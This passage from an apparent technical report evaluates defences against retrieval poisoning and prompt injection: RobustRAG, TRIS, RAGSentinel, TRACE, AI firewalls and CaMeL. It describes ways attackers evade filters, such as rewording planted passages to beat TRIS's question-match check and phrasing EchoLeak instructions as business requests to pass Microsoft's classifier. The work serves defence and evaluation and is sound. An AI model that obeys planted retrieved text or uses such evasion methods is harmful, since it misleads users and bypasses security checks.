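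Free-text answers need a further step because answers with much the same meaning, such as "30 days" and "within a month", can be worded differently. RobustRAG can extract keywords from the separate answers, keep those that occur often enough and have the model write a final answer from them. This makes it harder to guarantee a correct answer. Xu and colleagues report that, under a limited attack, the system could guarantee one for 69–71% of questions in a multiple-choice set, but for only 31–38% when it had to write its own answers to questions from the same source.

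Separating the passages also makes it harder to answer questions that require several of them. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, tested RobustRAG with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, which consists of such questions, its accuracy without an attack was 55–57%, compared with 71–76% for ordinary retrieval. Attacks that planted one document among ten still succeeded on 23–34% of these questions. Perhaps too few legitimate passages contained enough information on their own to answer a question and outweigh the planted one.

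Munir and colleagues also tested a simplified version of RobustRAG, but two runs in nominally the same setting gave very different results. Under attack, it answered 5% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly in one run and 53% of 30 questions in a later run. They could not explain the difference and based no claim on the lower figure. Their count of language model calls, 31 to 36 per question, is more reliable.

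### Removing suspicious passages

Other systems try to remove planted passages and then give the remaining ones to the model together. TRIS, which Munir and colleagues published in September 2026, uses three checks:

- It converts the retrieved passages into embeddings with a second encoder, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest cluster.
- It compares the start of each passage with the question and discards any that repeat it closely. "How long do customers have to return goods?" contains seven pairs of neighbouring words, and a planted text that opens with the question contains all seven. An honest policy would probably contain only one or two.
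- It asks a language model to answer the question from memory, and removes passages that strongly contradict this answer without evidence of a genuine update.

By default, TRIS runs the third check only if the first two disagree. In the test described earlier, with five planted texts per question and 50 retrieved passages, TRIS reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. It also restored most of the lost accuracy, though on HotpotQA the system answered only 58% of questions correctly, compared with 74% when there was no attack.

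Most of the defence's success came from the comparison with the question. On Natural Questions, this comparison alone reduced the attack's success rate to 4%, while clustering alone left it at 33%. An attacker can evade the comparison by rewording the question, for example as "What is the time limit for sending back a purchase?", which shares no word pairs with the original. The table shows how the result on Natural Questions varies with how the attacker writes the planted text.

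| Start of the planted text | No defence | First two checks | All three checks on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question itself | 67% | 3% | 9% |
| A reworded question | 45% | 32% | 15% |
| Words chosen with knowledge of the encoder | about 74% | 53% | 28% |

The three rows come from slightly different experiments, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. On average, 4.97 of the five reworded texts still reached the top 50 passages.

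The third check helps against the harder attacks, but it also removes some legitimate passages, which may be why it made the result in the top row slightly worse. It adds 16 to 19 seconds per question, compared with about 0.35 seconds in total for the default. It also depends on what the model already knows. When Munir and colleagues asked about ten recent events the model had not learned about, the check abstained every time. Abstaining is better than guessing, but the check would not help with a question about a company's private refund limit.

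TRIS needs a fairly large set of passages. When it retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85–93% of the time. Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering, but the attacker had also planted five texts, enough to fill all five places. They also report that, with fairer settings, a rival filter called TrustRAG performed about as well as TRIS against reworded attacks, and that replacing the second encoder with the original one made no statistically significant difference. They did not test attackers who know which encoder TRIS uses for clustering.

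#### Looking for outliers

RAGSentinel (August 2026) looks for passages that affect a model differently from the rest. It runs the question through a separate encoder, first alone and then with each passage, and records how far each passage shifts the encoder's internal state. It then subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and measures how far each passage is from the consensus of the others.

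RAGSentinel finds that consensus using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts. An outlier affects this point much less than it affects an average. If nine genuine passages are at 1 on a line and a planted one is at –9, the average is 0 but the median is 1. RAGSentinel discards passages far from the median and gives the model at most half of the original set.

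Quan and colleagues prove that the method removes every planted passage if most passages are honest and certain conditions on distance hold. Those conditions are very strict. Suppose one of ten passages is planted, and let *D* be the greatest distance between any two honest shifts.

- After RAGSentinel subtracts the average, the ten shifts add up to zero. The average of the nine honest ones is therefore one-ninth as long as the planted one, and points the opposite way.
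- The theorem requires the honest average to be longer than 10/(10 – 2) × *D*, or 1.25*D*.
- The planted shift must then be longer than 9 × 1.25*D* = 11.25*D*. Its distance from the honest average is more than 11.25*D* + 1.25*D* = 12.5*D*.

The planted passage must be more than 12 times as far from the average of the honest passages as the two most different honest passages are from each other. Passages from different websites probably rarely agree that closely, so the experiments are a better guide to the method than the theorem is.

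In those experiments, with one planted document among ten, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 3–11% of questions, compared with 32–61% without a defence. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three question collections. The times are averages from Quan and colleagues' separate speed test.

| Defence | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Attack success rate | Seconds per question |
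|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 53% | 40% | 0.5 |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 71% | 12% | 3.1 |
| TrustRAG | 80% | 79% | 12% | 2.6 |
| RAGSentinel | 68% | 66% | 5% | 1.0 |

Quan and colleagues emphasise the low attack success rate, but RAGSentinel also gave fewer correct answers than TrustRAG, even under attack. It removes half the evidence, and some questions need it. The loss of correct answers was smaller with the other two models. Quan and colleagues call the extra computing time negligible, although it doubled the time per question. Whether RAGSentinel is worth using depends on how harmful an attacker's answer would be compared with an ordinary mistake or a failure to answer.

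RAGSentinel fails as planted documents approach a majority. With one or two planted documents among ten, the attack succeeded on fewer than 14% of questions. With four or more, wrong answers outnumbered correct ones. An attacker who can plant five texts per question, as in the original PoisonedRAG experiment, may therefore defeat it. Attackers who knew how the defence worked raised their success rate only slightly, for example from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA, but they had no access to its encoder.

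Xu and colleagues found a wider mismatch between attacks and defences. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 describe attacks meant to affect many questions or records that the attacker does not know in advance. Only two of the 56 defence papers cover protection against such attacks, and both concern privacy. A filter that does well on 100 known questions may fail to detect a campaign that slightly changes thousands of answers about one company.

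### Tracing an answer to its documents

If a planted passage gets through, an organisation needs to find and delete it. RAGForensics, an earlier system, starts from an answer that somebody already suspects and uses a language model to identify which retrieved passages led to it. Deleting those passages can stop them from causing more wrong answers, though it comes too late to prevent the first.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, tried to find the attacker's answer before the model responds. Their method, TRACE, measures how much each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will say "Yes, the answer is:". For a token with embedding *x*, the influence is the length of the gradient,

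‖∇ₓ log *P*(response | passage)‖

A large value means that a slight change in the token's embedding would change the probability a lot. TRACE selects the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase appears in enough passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with that word or phrase as the response. It raises an alarm if influential words again recur across several passages.

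In tests with five planted texts per question and five retrieved passages, TRACE's most sensitive setting detected more than 90% of attacks for nearly all of the six models. A different setting kept false alarms below 10%. A setting between the two detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions, averaged over three models. At that rate, a company with 10,000 clean questions a day would get about 1,300 false alarms daily.

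TRACE looks for agreement on an answer, so it can also flag honest documents that agree. Its false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions that the researchers selected because at least three honest passages supported the correct answer. They present TRACE as a first screening step and acknowledge that it can't determine whether the agreement is malicious.

At the sensitive setting, TRACE identified part of the attacker's answer for about 90% of questions from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and for more than 70% from HotpotQA. An investigator could use that part to search the rest of the index for the same claim. TRACE took about a second per question with two of the models and nine seconds with a third, and was faster than RAGForensics in each case. But it requires the model's gradients, which commercial services do not normally provide. It would also probably miss CorruptRAG and similar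 attacks that plant only one document, because it relies on the same words recurring in several documents.

### Filters sold as AI firewalls

Vendors sell AI firewalls that examine prompts, retrieved documents or a model's replies and block text that resembles an attack. Many combine a trained classifier with lists of known phrases. They fill a gap left by conventional firewalls and should catch many of the crude instructions that researchers found on web pages.

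Filters for malicious instructions are much less useful against a careful attacker. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier by wording their instructions as an ordinary business request. A false refund policy or the valve's pressure limit would also get past such a filter, because neither contains malicious instructions. Attackers who adapt to a filter generally succeed much more often than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest.

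Independent evidence for particular products is hard to find. The eight agencies say the effectiveness of AI security tools can be difficult to verify, and advise users to assess the tools before relying on them. Academic defences have a similar problem, since Xu and colleagues found that few had been tested against attackers who knew how the defences worked. A buyer could ask the vendor for a test that uses the buyer's own documents and reports the false-alarm rate. The buyer could also ask for testers who know how the product works and are allowed to revise their attacks after each failure.

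An AI firewall is therefore a reasonable extra layer of defence, especially if it logs what it blocks, but it does not justify giving an assistant access to payments or confidential files.

### Limiting what a model can do

The last chance to prevent harm comes when a model tries to act on what it has read. Controls at this stage are designed for the possibility that the model will obey a malicious instruction. The simplest is the rule David C cites, which removes an assistant's privileges when it reads a stranger's email. However, this also stops the assistant from reading an invoice and then paying it.

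CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google DeepMind and other institutions published in 2025, allows some tasks of this kind. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the latest invoice from a supplier:

- A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
- A second model reads the email and extracts those two values. It has no access to tools.
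- An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before the payment, it checks a policy, which might allow only account numbers that the company has already approved.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the second model cannot add one. The email can still cause the second model to extract the attacker's account number. The interpreter tracks that this number came from an email, so it can block the payment or ask the user to confirm it. Unlike a filter, this protection does not depend on recognising the attacker's wording.

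An assistant protected by CaMeL can't complete some legitimate tasks. If a user writes "Do what Anna asks in her email", the planning model can't write the program without knowing what Anna asked. In the published tests, CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who receive too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers described the same year, also tracks which information is trustworthy and allows or blocks actions accordingly.

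These restrictions do not ensure that answers are correct, and even an assistant with no tools can give a technician the wrong pressure limit. Checking important figures against an independent record is more useful against such errors than restricting the model.

### The earliest useful control for each failure

The table lists the first point at which each failure can realistically be caught. It includes drift, gradual change and planted memories, which the trials in this section did not cover.

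| Failure | Earliest useful control | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces a web page or file after review | Hash recorded at the review | Follows from how hashes work; one dataset shows a high rate of harmless mismatches | Poison that was present before the review |
| Poisoned training text | Choice of sources, then quarantine and filtering | Agencies' recommendations, with no reported trial | Fluent prose and traits hidden in harmless-looking data |
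| Tampering with a published model's weights | Signature check before loading | Follows from how signatures work | Tampering before the developer signed the model |
| Backdoor in a signed model | Scan of the model before use | 36 of 41 models in one trial and 14 of 14 small models in another | Varied triggers, adaptive attackers and frontier models |
| Planted documents in an index | Limits on who can add documents, then filtering or voting at retrieval | Laboratory trials, mostly with 100 questions and older or small models | Planted majorities and facts that only one document contains |
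| Honest but wrong or outdated document | Review by someone who knows the subject, with a date for the next review | Reasoning only | Cost of expert time and errors that reviewers miss |
| Hidden instructions to an assistant | Limits on tools before the assistant reads untrusted text | Design arguments and laboratory tests of agents | Lost tasks and false statements in answers |
| Planted memories | User's approval before the assistant saves a memory | Reasoning only | Users who approve without reading |
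| Vector drift | Encoder version stored with each embedding, plus regular test queries | Simulated encoder upgrades and real code changes | Rare queries and new vocabulary |
| Ingestion loop or slow poisoning | Labels on AI-written text and a fixed baseline | Simulations and calculations | Unlabelled text and legitimate change |
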